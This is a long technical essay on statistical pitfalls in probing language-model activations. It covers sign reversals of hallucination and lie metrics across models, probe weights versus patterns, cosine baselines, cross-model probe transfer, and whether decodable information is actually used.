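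Small effects add up when they have the same sign. Suppose the true effect in each of 20 people is half a standard error. The average signed effect is then expected to be $0.5\times\sqrt{20}=2.2$ of its own standard errors above zero, which is significant. The average squared effect is expected to be 1.25, compared with 1 from noise alone. With 20 people, noise makes this average vary with a standard deviation of 0.32, so an excess of 0.25 is unremarkable. If the effect is instead +2 in ten people and −2 in the other ten, the signed average is expected to be 0 and the squared average 5, far above the 1 expected from noise. A directional test can therefore miss effects that a non-directional test detects, and vice versa, so neither is a stricter version of the other.

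Anatomical differences can make a shared pattern look like an individual one, because voxels won't line up if the pattern sits a few millimetres apart in two brains. Gilron and colleagues doubt that misalignment fully explains their results, partly because alignment works well enough for traditional analyses. Researchers comparing a scalar metric such as entropy across language models don't have to align coordinates, because they can compute it the same way in every model, but they do have to decide which layer of one model corresponds to which layer of another.

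### Why average accuracy says little about the typical case

Allefeld, Görgen and Haynes (2016), in *Valid population inference for information-based imaging*, identified a further problem with testing whether the average accuracy is above chance. A measured accuracy can fall below 50% through bad luck, but the true accuracy of a properly fitted classifier can't. It is 50% if a person's data carry no information about the conditions and higher if they carry any. The true average can therefore equal 50% only if everyone's true accuracy is 50%. Rejecting the hypothesis that the average is 50% shows that some people's data carry information, but not that most people's do.

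When a test uses signed effects, more variation between people makes the average less certain, so a significant result is less likely. But in simulations by Allefeld and colleagues where the average signed effect was zero, more variation between people made a significant result more likely for the test on accuracies, and the increase was steeper with more voxels. That test could also give a significant result with high probability when only a small minority of people had any effect.

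Their argument applies only when researchers fit and test a classifier on the same contrast in the same person. A classifier moved to a new setting can have a true accuracy below chance, just as A's classifier has a true AUC of 0.144 in B.

Allefeld and colleagues propose estimating prevalence, the share $\gamma$ of the population whose data carry information. Take the lowest accuracy among $N$ people, and let $p$ be the probability that a person with no information would score at least that high. A randomly chosen person reaches this level by chance with probability $(1-\gamma)p$, or has a real effect and reaches it with probability at most $\gamma$. The probability that all $N$ people reach it is therefore at most

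$$\big[(1-\gamma)\,p+\gamma\big]^N .$$

Setting this equal to the significance level $\alpha$ and solving for $\gamma$ gives the largest prevalence that the data can rule out:

$$\gamma_0=\frac{\alpha^{1/N}-p}{1-p}.$$

If $p$ is practically zero, this is $\alpha^{1/N}$. With 12 people and $\alpha=0.05$, even perfect data can only show that more than 78% of the population have the effect. In an experiment on 12 people who viewed objects of different categories, Allefeld and colleagues could establish at most 70%, because they used a finite number of permutations. About half of the voxels that showed any effect reached that limit.

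Papers on language models usually test fewer models than this. With three models, perfect results show only that more than 37% of models carry the information, and it takes five to show that a majority do. These figures assume that the models are independent draws from a population, which is doubtful when several come from one developer. Prevalence also doesn't measure whether the metric rises or falls. If half the models in a population resemble A and half resemble B, the prevalence is still 100%.

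### One model, opposite signs

A metric can reverse direction within a single model. In *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.1 8B ready-made answers to simple questions, such as "What is 46 × 53?". They damaged the answers by putting in a wrong number, repeating the sentence several times with conflicting numbers, or cutting the answer off early. They then computed three metrics that researchers had used, or could use, to detect hallucinations.

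Two of these come from the same quantities. Let $H$ be the matrix of activations at one layer, with a row for each of $m$ tokens, and let $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_m$ be the eigenvalues of $HH^\top$. The hidden score and the matrix entropy are

$$\mathrm{HS}=\frac1m\sum_i\log\lambda_i,\qquad \mathrm{ME}=-\sum_i q_i\log q_i,\quad q_i=\frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j\lambda_j}.$$

The first two metrics are supposed to measure how spread out the activations are. The third, the attention score, averages the logarithm of each token's attention to itself. The table gives AUROCs for the most severe version of each error on the multiplication questions, treating a higher value of each metric as a sign of hallucination.

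| Metric | Wrong number | Repeated with conflicting numbers | Cut short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden score | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| Matrix entropy | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Attention score | 0.86 | 0.00 | 0.99 |

Yeats and colleagues report the highest AUROC over all layers, so 0.00 means that the metric was lower for practically every damaged answer at every layer. Fitting a separate classifier for each kind of error could change the hidden score's AUROCs from 0.92, 0.00 and 0.99 to 0.92, 1.00 and 0.99, and a reader might then conclude that the score detects every kind of hallucination.

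Length probably explains much of the reversal. Repeating a sentence adds tokens, and cutting it short removes them. Matrix entropy can be at most $\log m$, so it can rise higher in long texts. The hidden score tends to fall in long texts because it depends on how far each token's activation lies from all combinations of the earlier ones, and a long text has more of those combinations, especially if it is repetitive. The attention score also tends to fall when a token has more earlier tokens to attend to. These tendencies predict all six AUROCs in the last two columns. But they don't explain why all three metrics rose, with AUROCs of 0.99, when a word such as "probably" was inserted, which also made the answers longer.

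A metric's baseline can shift as well as its direction. For wrong numbers, the hidden score had an AUROC of 0.92 on multiplication, 0.69 on historical dates and 0.53 on counting words. When Yeats and colleagues combined the three subjects, the AUROC was only 0.57, because correct answers in one subject scored as high as wrong answers in another. Yeats and colleagues corrected for this by comparing each answer with copies in which they had changed the number slightly. On the mildest errors, this raised the combined AUROC from 0.56 to 0.96.

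*When Thinking Hurts* (2026) reports a metric that reversed direction between two benchmarks in a single model that answers questions about images. The paper used the entropy of the model's answer, which is high when the model is unsure, to predict false positives, where the model wrongly says yes. The AUROC was 0.726 on HallusionBench and 0.392 on POPE. The paper attributes the low score to the model being generally more confident when it said yes than when it said no, whether or not it was right. Since every false positive is a yes, higher confidence was associated with error on POPE.

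### Related models, opposite signs

*A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measures how closely the distances between a prompt's activations resemble distances along the branches of a tree. For any four tokens $a,b,c,d$, there are three sums of distances to compare: $d(a,b)+d(c,d)$, $d(a,c)+d(b,d)$ and $d(a,d)+d(b,c)$. In a tree, the two largest sums are always equal. Yang and colleagues estimated half the gap between these two sums from 2,000 sets of four tokens and divided it by the largest distance in the prompt. The result is 0 for a perfect tree and grows as the distances become less tree-like.

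The table compares this metric's median values at the final layer for prompts from two of the four benchmarks tested, HumanEval (programming tasks) and MATH500 (mathematics problems), in six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

| Model | Code | Mathematics | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.522 | 0.422 | +0.100 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.448 | 0.418 | +0.030 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 0.676 | 0.549 | +0.127 |
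| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.539 | 0.476 | +0.063 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.694 | 0.600 | +0.094 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder-Instruct | 0.438 | 0.474 | −0.036 |

Code was less tree-like than mathematics in five models and more tree-like in the sixth, which had extra training on code. Of the four benchmarks, code was the least tree-like in the base version of Qwen and the most tree-like in the coder version. If the values are roughly normal, the quartiles that Yang and colleagues report imply that the metric separates code from mathematics with an AUC of about 0.95 in the base model and 0.25 in the coder model. Classifiers fitted separately to each model would score 0.95 and 0.75, so the reversal would look like a slightly weaker effect.

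These two models have the same architecture and size, so the reversal must come from training. Instruction tuning alone doesn't explain it, because the ordinary Instruct version keeps the positive sign. Prompt length is also unlikely to explain it, since all the models read the same prompts and the Qwen versions tokenize text in much the same way.

*Detecting Hallucination in LLMs* (Jalilifard, Rocha and colleagues, 2026) compared attention in four models during correct and hallucinated answers to factual questions. In Phi-4 and Qwen3-32B, tokens in hallucinated answers put more attention weight on themselves in most attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. In Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, the pattern was reversed, though less significant. Linear probes that combined this measure with other attention features still had AUCs between 0.75 and 0.85 in all four models,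 over two datasets and two sampling temperatures.

Jalilifard and colleagues conclude that hallucinations have a consistent signature, impaired sharing of context between tokens. But they count both excessive self-attention and overly diffuse attention as impaired sharing, so results with opposite signs in different models equally support the claim. Their better evidence comes from Forman–Ricci curvature, a graph measure whose low values indicate a bottleneck in the flow of information. At the last layer, curvature was lower for hallucinated answers in all four models, although in Phi-4 and Qwen this held for only a majority of heads. This claim specifies a direction, so a fifth model with higher curvature for hallucinated answers would refute it.

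Sometimes the metric itself changes from model to model. *Geometry of Reason* (2026) compared valid and invalid mathematical proofs in seven models and found differences of 2.09 to 3.30 standard deviations, which it presents as overwhelming evidence that the signature isn't specific to one architecture. However, the metric and layer with the strongest effect differed between models, and Qwen-0.5B was the only one where the strongest effect came from an entropy at layer 0. The results support the claim that, in each model tested, at least one metric of this family separates the proofs. They leave open whether any single metric does so in every model at a comparable layer and with the same sign.

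Weak effects can also look like disagreement. On TruthfulQA, Aiersilan's best probes reached AUCs of 0.90 to 0.92 in all three models, while attention entropy scored 0.60 in Llama, 0.58 in Mistral and 0.49 in Qwen. With about 200 answers per class, an AUC near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.03, so Qwen's score shows no effect rather than a reversed one. But Aiersilan measured entropy at three layers and reported the highest AUC, which would have hidden any strongly reversed effects, such as AUCs of 0.2, at Qwen's other two layers.

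### What opposite signs rule out

If a metric clearly rises in one model and falls in another under the same conditions, no rule of the form "this metric is higher in lies" can hold for both, so the models don't share a scalar signature of lying in that metric, however high their separate AUCs are. They could still use the same mechanism, because how a mechanism relates to a metric depends on details of the model.

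Suppose two models each use an attention head to detect words in a passage that support an answer. In model A, the head spreads its attention evenly over the passage by default and concentrates on a match when there is one. In model B, the head attends to the first token of the text by default and spreads its attention over all the supporting words when there are any. An unsupported answer therefore produces high attention entropy in A and low attention entropy in B. Both heads do the same job, and erasing either one might make its model worse at spotting unsupported answers.

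The choice of layer can reverse the sign of a difference in a metric, even within one model. In Yang and colleagues' base version of Qwen, the median at the embeddings was 0.860 for mathematics and 0.310 for TruthfulQA. Both medians were 0.996 in the middle layers, and at the final layer mathematics was lower, at 0.549 against 0.604. Comparing mathematics with TruthfulQA at the embeddings of one model and the final layer of another could therefore give differences of opposite sign, even if the models were identical.

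Normalisation can also reverse a difference. Yang and colleagues divide the gap in their metric by the largest distance. Suppose the gap averages 10 for honest answers and 12 for lies. If the largest distances are 20 and 30, the normalised values are 0.5 and 0.4, so lies now score lower than honest answers. Similarly, in Yeats and colleagues' data, the hidden score and the matrix entropy summarise the same eigenvalues but move in opposite directions when an answer repeats itself. Before treating a reversal as a difference between models, researchers should check that it persists under reasonable changes to the formula. Yang and colleagues did this for code that the models had generated, and the coder version remained more tree-like than the base version with three other distance measures.

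### What matching signs leave open

Agreement between models is also weaker evidence than it seems. In Aiersilan's HaluEval experiment, where each prompt included a passage of evidence, first-layer attention entropy was higher for hallucinated answers in all three models, with AUCs of 0.94, 0.90 and 0.87. Aiersilan suggests that attention concentrates on the relevant words when the passage supports the answer.

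However, all three models were run on the same 400 texts, so any difference in wording between the two kinds of answer was the same for all of them. Surface features also influence the first layer most directly, because no earlier layer has processed the text. If hallucinated answers were longer, or ended in words that didn't appear in the passage, first-layer entropy could rise in every model without any of them evaluating the answer. Testing more models on these texts wouldn't remove such differences, so it would be more useful to test new texts with answers matched for length and wording.

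In *Curved Inference II*, Manson (2025) explicitly requires a pattern to have the same sign across models before calling it universal. The paper's metric, semantic surface area, adds up how far and how sharply the activations move as a model processes a text. It averaged about 1,500 in Llama 3.2 3B and 10,000 in Gemma 3 1B, so comparing raw values would have been meaningless. Manson instead compared types of response within each model and found that explanations had a larger surface area than evasive answers in both models.

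Checking the sign was the right approach, but two models can't establish a universal pattern, and some of the comparisons were very uneven. Under one type of prompt, 60 of the 63 Gemma responses that Manson analysed were evasive, leaving only three to compare them with. The metric is also a sum over steps, so it can grow with the length of the text. If explanations are longer than evasions, as one would expect, length could produce the same sign in any model.

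### Counting models and reporting signs

The simplest way to test whether an effect has the same sign across models is to count the models with each sign. If positive and negative effects were equally likely, the probability that eight independent models all agree would be $2\times(1/2)^8=0.008$. The probability of a split of at least 7 to 1 would be 0.07, and of at least 6 to 2, 0.29. Significance at the 5% level requires at least six models, since the probability that five all agree is 0.06. The test is also weak, because if 90% of all models had a positive effect, eight randomly chosen ones would all agree only 43% of the time.

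Four of Yang and colleagues' six models are versions of Qwen2.5, so they aren't independent of one another. Comparing them helps show what further training changes, but they add little to a count of independent models.

A sign test also discards the size of each effect, which matters with a 6 to 2 split. For example, with 50 examples per class in each model, the 95% intervals might be about ±0.4 standard deviations. If the two exceptions have measured effects of −0.1, their true effects might well be positive. If they have measured effects of −1.5, they are real reversals, and the sign isn't universal, regardless of the sign test's $p$-value of 0.29.

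Researchers should therefore report a signed effect for each model, in standard deviations and with an interval, at a layer they fixed in advance. They can also report each model's signed difference in obvious confounds such as length, because an average over models can hide the kind of confound that Todd and colleagues found. They can then choose the sign using all models but one and test it on the model left out, which is the equivalent of Gilron and colleagues' directional classifier. In the example of models A and B, this gives an AUC of 0.144 whichever model is left out.

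Fixing the layer in advance need not lower performance much. *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* (2026) reported results at the middle layer of five models on six benchmarks, without adjusting signs or layers to improve the final AUC. Four rules that instead chose the layer with the highest value of some diagnostic did worse than the middle layer, by 1.7 to 6.2 percentage points on average. The loss relative to the best layer varies, since the AUC differed between layers by only 0.02 in one case and by 0.19 in another.

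The middle layer may be a different stage of processing in different models. On ordinary text, Aiersilan's probes peaked at layers 13 to 18 of 32 in Llama and Mistral but at layers 19 to 25 of 28 in Qwen. Yang and colleagues recommend showing at least a rough profile over depth next to any single-layer result. This lets readers see whether two models disagree at every depth or follow the same curve but cross zero at different depths.

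## Why probes with equal AUC can point in different directions

AUC is a single number, but a linear probe's direction lies in a space with thousands of dimensions, so two probes can have the same AUC and point in very different directions. This matters because researchers often name a direction after the property it detects, such as "the truth direction". They then use the angle between two directions to judge whether two models, or two versions of one model, represent the property in the same way.

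### Many directions, one AUC

Suppose two coordinates of the activations always have the same value, x. Probes with weights (0, 1) and (2, −1) then give every example the same score, because 2x − x = x. Their AUCs are therefore identical, even though their directions are 117° apart. Coordinates in a real model are only partly correlated, so such probes give slightly different scores, but their AUCs can still be almost equal.

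Small datasets constrain the probe's direction even less. With 400 training examples in 4,096 dimensions, a subspace of at least 3,696 dimensions is perpendicular to every training activation. Adding any vector from that subspace to the probe direction leaves the training scores unchanged. All these probes fit the training data equally well, so the penalty on large weights determines the choice by favouring the shortest vector.

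When AUCs are close to 1, probes can point in very different directions even if the coordinates are uncorrelated. In the normal model with uncorrelated coordinates of equal variance, a probe at an angle $\theta$ to the best probe separates the classes by $d\cos\theta$. If $d$ is 5, the best probe has an AUC of 0.9998, and a probe 45° away still has an AUC of 0.994. Two such probes on opposite sides of the best one have the same AUC but are at right angles to each other.

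### Weights and patterns

A large weight on a coordinate doesn't mean that the coordinate carries the signal. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give an example with two measurements. The first contains a signal $s$ and some noise $n$, and the second contains only the same noise:

$$x_1 = s + n, \qquad x_2 = n .$$

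The best weights are (1, −1), because $x_1 - x_2 = s$. The two weights are equally large, although $x_2$ contains no signal. In a language model, $x_1$ might rise with both lying and answer length, and $x_2$ with length alone. A probe for lying would then use $x_2$ to subtract the effect of length. A researcher who took the probe's weights to show where the model represents lying would wrongly include $x_2$.

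Haufe and colleagues therefore distinguish the weights, which extract the signal, from the pattern, which describes how each coordinate changes with the signal. For a linear probe, the pattern is

$$a = \frac{\Sigma_x w}{w^\top \Sigma_x w},$$

where $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance matrix of the activations over all examples. Each entry of $a$ is the slope from a regression of one coordinate on the probe's score. If $s$ and $n$ are uncorrelated and have variances of 1 and 4,

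$$\Sigma_x w = \begin{pmatrix}5 & 4\\ 4 & 4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\ -1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1\\ 0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The score has a variance of 1, so the pattern is (1, 0), which correctly leaves out $x_2$.

A coordinate without signal can even get the larger weight. In another example by Haufe and colleagues, the classes differ on $x_1$ but not on $x_2$, and the noise in the two coordinates is correlated. The best weights are proportional to (1, 2). The label correlates at 0.83 with $x_1$, 0.04 with $x_2$, and 0.92 with the weighted sum. The pattern is again proportional to (1, 0).

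In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) point out that the pattern of a linear discriminant is always proportional to the difference of class means. Two common probes, the linear discriminant and the difference of means, are therefore a set of weights and its pattern, and there is no reason to expect them to point the same way. In three models, the best discriminants for truthfulness and sentiment had AUCs of 0.96 to 0.98, while the difference of means had AUCs of 0.60 to 0.89. The cosine between the two directions was 0.25 to 0.46.

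A pattern doesn't correct a confounded probe. If the probe detects answer length, its pattern shows which coordinates vary with length.

Hebart and Baker (2017), in *Deconstructing multivariate decoding for the study of brain function*, discuss a 2006 competition in which teams used brain scans to predict how people had rated segments of a film. Many of the voxels that the winning classifier used were in the brain's fluid-filled ventricles and other regions associated with physiological noise. Hebart and Baker suggest that these voxels reflected head movement and other bodily changes that correlated with the ratings. The classifier may also have used them to subtract noise from other voxels, as in the two-measurement example, and its weights alone don't show which explanation is correct.

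The sign of a coefficient can mislead in the same way when a classifier combines several scalar metrics. Suppose lies raise attention entropy by 0.5 standard deviations and activation norm by 1, and the two metrics have a correlation of 0.8 within each class. Discriminant analysis gives entropy a weight proportional to 0.5 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.3 and norm a weight proportional to 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. Entropy gets a negative coefficient even though it is higher in lies, because an answer whose norm is 1 standard deviation higher typically has an entropy 0.8 higher, and lies raise entropy by only 0.5.

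In a second model with the same two effects but a correlation of 0.3, both coefficients would be positive. Coefficients with opposite signs therefore don't show that a metric rises in one model and falls in another. Researchers have to compare the metric's average in the two classes to find that out.

### What a cosine can show

Researchers usually measure how closely two directions agree by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. For random directions in $D$ dimensions, the cosine averages 0 and has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{D}$. That is 0.031 for 1,024 dimensions and 0.016 for 4,096, so two random directions are usually almost perpendicular.

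Llorente-Saguer compared directions from two ways of extracting activations. One, max-pooling, takes the largest value of each coordinate over the tokens of a prompt, and the other uses only the last token. The main study of harmful prompts covered 12 models, but this comparison needs a chat format, so it covers only the four instruction-tuned ones. The table gives each direction's AUROC on activations extracted the same way and on activations extracted the other way.

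| Model (Llorente-Saguer) | Angle | Max-pool direction: own / other | Last-token direction: own / other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 77.9° | 0.982 / 0.966 | 0.990 / 0.906 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 72.2° | 0.990 / 0.975 | 0.986 / 0.948 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 77.0° | 0.992 / 0.996 | 0.998 / 0.921 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 63.3° | 0.996 / 0.994 | 0.989 / 0.985 |

The directions are about 73° apart on average, yet they are nearly interchangeable as detectors. If activations scattered equally in every direction, a probe 73° from one with an AUC of 0.991 would have an AUC of about 0.76. The max-pool directions averaged an AUC of 0.983 on last-token activations, so those activations must scatter much less along those directions.

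The angle between the directions is 73°, which corresponds to a cosine of 0.29. For random pairs of directions in 1,024 dimensions, that is about nine standard deviations from the mean of 0. By this standard, the two directions are much more closely aligned than random ones, although Llorente-Saguer calls them near-orthogonal.

That standard may be too easy to meet, because the $1/\sqrt{D}$ rule assumes that every direction is equally likely. In the earlier example, where one of 4,096 coordinates had 4,096 times the variance of each of the others, two random vectors drawn with the same covariance would have an absolute cosine of around 0.34, so a cosine of 0.29 would be unremarkable. Directions fitted to shuffled labels would make a better baseline, since they reflect the actual covariance.

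Llorente-Saguer also removed the difference-of-means direction from the stored max-pooled activations and trained a new probe on the remainder. The new probe's AUROC averaged only 0.598. Llorente-Saguer concludes that the signal is concentrated along one direction for each extraction method. However, removing the difference of means makes the two class means identical in the training data, which leaves a linear probe almost nothing to learn, no matter how many directions carried the signal before.

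Different fitting methods sometimes find similar directions. Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, compared 200 mathematics problems with 200 factual questions, roughly matched for length, in Qwen3-0.6B. The cosine similarity between the difference of means and the logistic regression weights averaged 0.85 across layers. It was lowest, at about 0.73, near layer 15, where both directions already had AUROCs at or near 1.

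Nabi takes this agreement as evidence of a low-dimensional structure. It shows that the choice of fitting method mattered little here, but a heavily penalised logistic regression approaches the difference of means on any balanced dataset, so the penalty alone can produce some agreement. Both methods also used the same examples and would have picked up the same confounds. A TF-IDF classifier, which had only the words, reached an AUROC of 0.991.

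### Would new examples give the same direction?

Split-half agreement measures how much a direction depends on the sample. A researcher divides the examples into two halves, fits a direction to each, and computes the cosine between them. If $\delta$ is the true difference of means, $v$ the total variance of the differences between paired examples, and $n$ the number of pairs in each half, the expected agreement is roughly

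$$r \approx \frac{|\delta|^2}{|\delta|^2 + v/n}.$$

*Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (Said, Oguntade and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to sentiment in four models. Tokenizer fertility is the average number of tokens per word. In each language, the researchers had 100 pairs of messages spread over 25 topics, and each pair had one pleased message and one annoyed message. They used ten topics to choose a layer and repeatedly split the other fifteen, keeping all pairs on a topic in the same half.

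| Language (Said and colleagues) | Tokens per word | Split-half agreement, last token |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.14 | 0.74–0.87 |
| Hausa | 1.78–2.03 | 0.59–0.76 |
| Yoruba | 2.57–2.95 | 0.10–0.40 |

Probes still predicted sentiment better than chance in every language. For Yoruba in the smallest Gemma 4 model, agreement was only 0.10, but a probe at the same layer classified 62.5% of messages correctly. Said and colleagues don't claim that fertility causes the differences between languages, because three languages are too few and fertility also varies with the amount of training data. Logistic regression weights were less reproducible than differences of means in all 23 usable combinations of model, language and pooling method.

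The model may have a stable direction even when agreement is low. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts that $k$ times as much data would raise an agreement of $r$ to $kr/(1+(k-1)r)$. Raising agreement from 0.25 to 0.9 would therefore require 27 times as much data, or about 200 topics in each half, where Said and colleagues had seven or eight. If agreement started at 0.8, about 17 topics in each half would be enough.

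Noise in the estimates also lowers the cosine between directions from different datasets. Suppose English and Yoruba had the same true direction, with split-half agreements of 0.8 and 0.25. Under the formula, the full samples have reliabilities of 0.89 and 0.40, and the expected cosine between the two estimates is the square root of their product, about 0.6. A researcher who ignored reliability might wrongly conclude that the two languages have different directions. Said and colleagues use this calculation only as a rough reference because it assumes independent errors. When they compared original texts with versions translated into English and back, the cosine exceeded the reference every time, as expected for texts with the same content.

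High agreement can come from a confound. In one model, the most reproducible layer for Yoruba had an agreement of 0.94 with mean pooling, but its direction had a cosine of 0.997 with a direction that separated long messages from short ones. Said and colleagues excluded layers where this overlap reached 0.15.

### Prompts, layers and further training

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that adding an instruction to the prompt can change a truth direction even when the statements stay the same. They trained probes on true and false statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." In one condition the prompt contained only the statement, and in another it first asked whether the statement was correct and ended with "Answer:". For simple facts, the two probe directions were almost perpendicular in the early and middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

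Probes trained with differently worded instructions agreed closely with one another, so not every change of wording has this effect. The conditions also ended in different tokens, a full stop and a colon, but when Poulis and colleagues ended both prompts with a full stop, the results were consistent in the layers where truth could be decoded. The model may process a statement differently when it has to judge it.

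A change of direction affected performance unevenly. For probes trained on statements alone, AUROC dropped sharply at certain layers when they scored simple facts with an instruction. Probes for arithmetic lost some performance but didn't drop as sharply.

The same study describes one direction that separates true statements from false ones in general and another that does so for plain statements but reverses when a statement contains "not". Any mixture of the two with positive weights separates plain statements, so training on plain statements alone doesn't determine which direction a probe should use.

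In layers 4 to 10, a probe trained on plain statements was almost perfect on new plain statements but had an AUROC near 0 on negated ones. Poulis and colleagues found that at layer 7, the direction that reverses under negation explained about 38% of the variance related to truth, compared with about 10% for the general direction, which does not reverse. The two directions explained equal shares at layer 12, and the general direction dominated in later layers.

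Further training can also rotate a direction. Llorente-Saguer compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions. In three of four families, the harm direction moved by 17° to 39°, and using the base model's direction on the tuned model lowered AUROC by at most 0.010. In Gemma 3, the direction moved by 73°. On the tuned model, the old direction had an AUROC of 0.922 and a detection rate of 17.5% at 1% false positives, while a new direction had an AUROC of 0.979 and a detection rate of 75.1%.

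Nabi compared Qwen3-0.6B with a version trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. The probe directions for the two models had an average cosine of 0.45, but new probes still reached an AUROC of 1.0. This shows that the information was still present after the training. A researcher has to apply the old direction to the new model, as Llorente-Saguer did, to find out whether an existing monitor would still work.

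### Carrying a probe from one model to another

Comparing directions by their cosine makes sense between a model and its further-trained version because the further training usually starts from the same coordinates. Separately trained models don't share coordinates, so the cosine between their directions means little, and it is undefined if the models have different widths. A model and a randomly rotated copy of it compute the same thing, yet their truth directions could have a cosine near 0.

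An alignment map gets around this problem. Researchers run models A and B on the same texts and fit a regression that predicts A's activations from B's:

$$h_A \approx M h_B + c .$$

Substituting this into the score of A's probe gives

$$w_A^\top h_A \approx (M^\top w_A)^\top h_B + \text{constant},$$

so $M^\top w_A$ is a probe for model B. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) used maps of this kind to move a probe from a model with 70 million parameters to a related one with 160 million. The transferred probe was about as accurate as one trained on the larger model.

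Sadeghi and Becker transferred probes for truthfulness and sentiment between models from three families, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. They fitted maps between the models' activations on 12,800 neutral Wikipedia texts, without labels and without any of the texts used to test the probes. In all 12 combinations, the transferred probe kept 81% to 91% of the amount by which the AUROC of the receiving model's own probe exceeded 0.5. If the receiving model's own probe had an AUROC of 0.97, for example, the transferred probe's would be between 0.88 and 0.93. Measured by $d$, which doesn't level off near 1 as AUROC does, the transferred probes kept 65% to 79%.

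The controls included a rotation-only map, a comparison with permuted labels, and a test that transferred each kind of direction using the other kind's rule. The last control matters because a difference of means that researchers want to add to B's activations has to go through the map from A to B, while a probe has to go through the transpose of the map from B to A. Each kind of direction transferred well only under its own rule.

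With ridge regression, $M^\top w_A$ is exactly the vector that a researcher would get by training a probe on B to predict the scores of A's probe on the neutral texts. A successful transfer therefore means that A's score is linearly decodable from B, which makes it unlikely that A's probe detected only a quirk of A. But a probe that detected a surface feature of the text would also transfer, because both models process the same texts. Researchers could test for this by predicting A's scores from word counts and checking whether the predictions separate the classes equally well.

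Failure to transfer is also hard to interpret. Sadeghi and Becker's maps explained 48% to 70% of the variance on new neutral texts but only 13% to 47% on the truthfulness and sentiment texts, so some of the loss may come from the maps. They also caution that their 12 combinations involve only three models and aren't independent.

### When the map creates the agreement

A flexible map can make unrelated activations appear to match. An unpenalised regression on $k$ unrelated features explains about $k/n$ of the variance in $n$ training examples. With 4,096 features and 12,800 texts, that is about 32%, and with fewer than 4,096 texts the fit is typically perfect. Sadeghi and Becker measured the fit on new texts, which reveals this overfitting. If the training texts are labelled, the map could also send all of B's lies to one point and all its honest answers to another, which could make almost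 any probe appear to transfer.

In *The Score Is Not the Structure*, Rahbar (2026) measured how much agreement fitting alone can create in a related setting. Rahbar trained language models to arrange 627 sentences in the same way as brain scans of people exposed to those sentences, which raised a similarity score from 0.10 to 0.34. Training towards shuffled or random targets also raised the score, to as much as 0.31, reaching 83% to 92% of the score obtained with the real scans.

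The equivalent control for an alignment map is to pair each text's activations in one model with a different text's activations in the other before fitting. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) used a shuffled control for maps between separately trained models of English and five other languages. The real map transferred facts between models, such as which city is a country's capital, while the shuffled map scored about 50%, the chance level. The study's maps were rotations, which preserve distances and angles and so have much less freedom than a regression.

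Researchers also need to check that a probe works on its own data before interpreting a failed transfer. Rahbar trained probes for grammatical errors in 17 languages within one multilingual model and found that they transferred less well between more distant languages. The correlation between distance and transfer was −0.66. But in four of the five most distant languages, the probe did no better than chance on new sentences in the same language. Without those four, the correlation was −0.47. Leaving them out also narrows the range of distances, which by itself weakens a correlation, so Rahbar concludes that the data can't separate the effect of distance from the effect of bad probes.

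## Whether the model uses what the probe reads

A probe that transfers well between two models may still detect something that neither model uses. Researchers can test this directly by intervening on the activations during a run and checking whether the model's behaviour changes.

### The decoder's dictum

Neuroscientists had this argument before AI researchers did. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein gave the name "decoder's dictum" to the assumption that if a classifier can decode information from a pattern of brain activity, the pattern probably represents that information. They argued against relying on it. For a lie probe, the full inference has five steps:

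1. A probe separates lies from honest answers in new data.
2. The activations therefore carry information about lying.
3. Because a simple probe can extract this information, later parts of the model could extract it too.
4. Later parts do extract it, so the activations represent lying.
5. What they extract affects the answer, so the model uses the representation.

The second step follows from the first if chance, leakage and confounds can't explain the score. The third depends on the choice of probe. *Use and usability* (2026) gives the example of the retina, which could be said to represent object identity if the decoder is complicated enough. The fourth step adds a new claim. According to *Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models* (2018), calling information a representation implies that the activity serves to convey it to other parts of the brain. An AUC can't show the equivalent for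 a model, because the probe isn't part of the model. The fifth step can also fail, since a later layer might extract the information for a purpose unrelated to the answer.

*Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) states as a formal proposition that a readout can decode a property from a representation even when no change to that property would alter a classifier's output probabilities. For example, if an activation has two coordinates and the classifier's output depends only on the first, a probe can decode the second perfectly even though changing it never affects the output.

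The best defence of the dictum concerns the third step. *Cognitive computational neuroscience* (2018) points out that downstream neurons could plausibly read linearly decodable information in a single step. This applies even more directly to transformers, where attention heads and MLP neurons start by computing weighted sums of the residual stream, as a linear probe does. Training also favours activations that help predict text, so information that training has made easier to decode is probably useful to the model.

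Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Latent Causal Probing*, show how to test whether the information a probe reads comes from the model's training. They trained a language model on short programs that move a robot around a grid. The training text gave only the first and last states of the grid, and they used probes to decode the states in between. They then used probes to decode the states that the same programs would produce under different rules, and compared the accuracy. If the different rules are no harder for a probe to learn, higher accuracy on the original rules shows that the model's training contributed to the score. This is good evidence that the model learned to encode the states, but it doesn't show that the model uses them to produce the next token.

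The dictum is therefore a reasonable guide to where to look, but it can't replace a test of whether the model uses the information. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a case from human vision in which researchers could decode an object's category from many parts of the visual system, but only some of those representations predicted how people categorised it.

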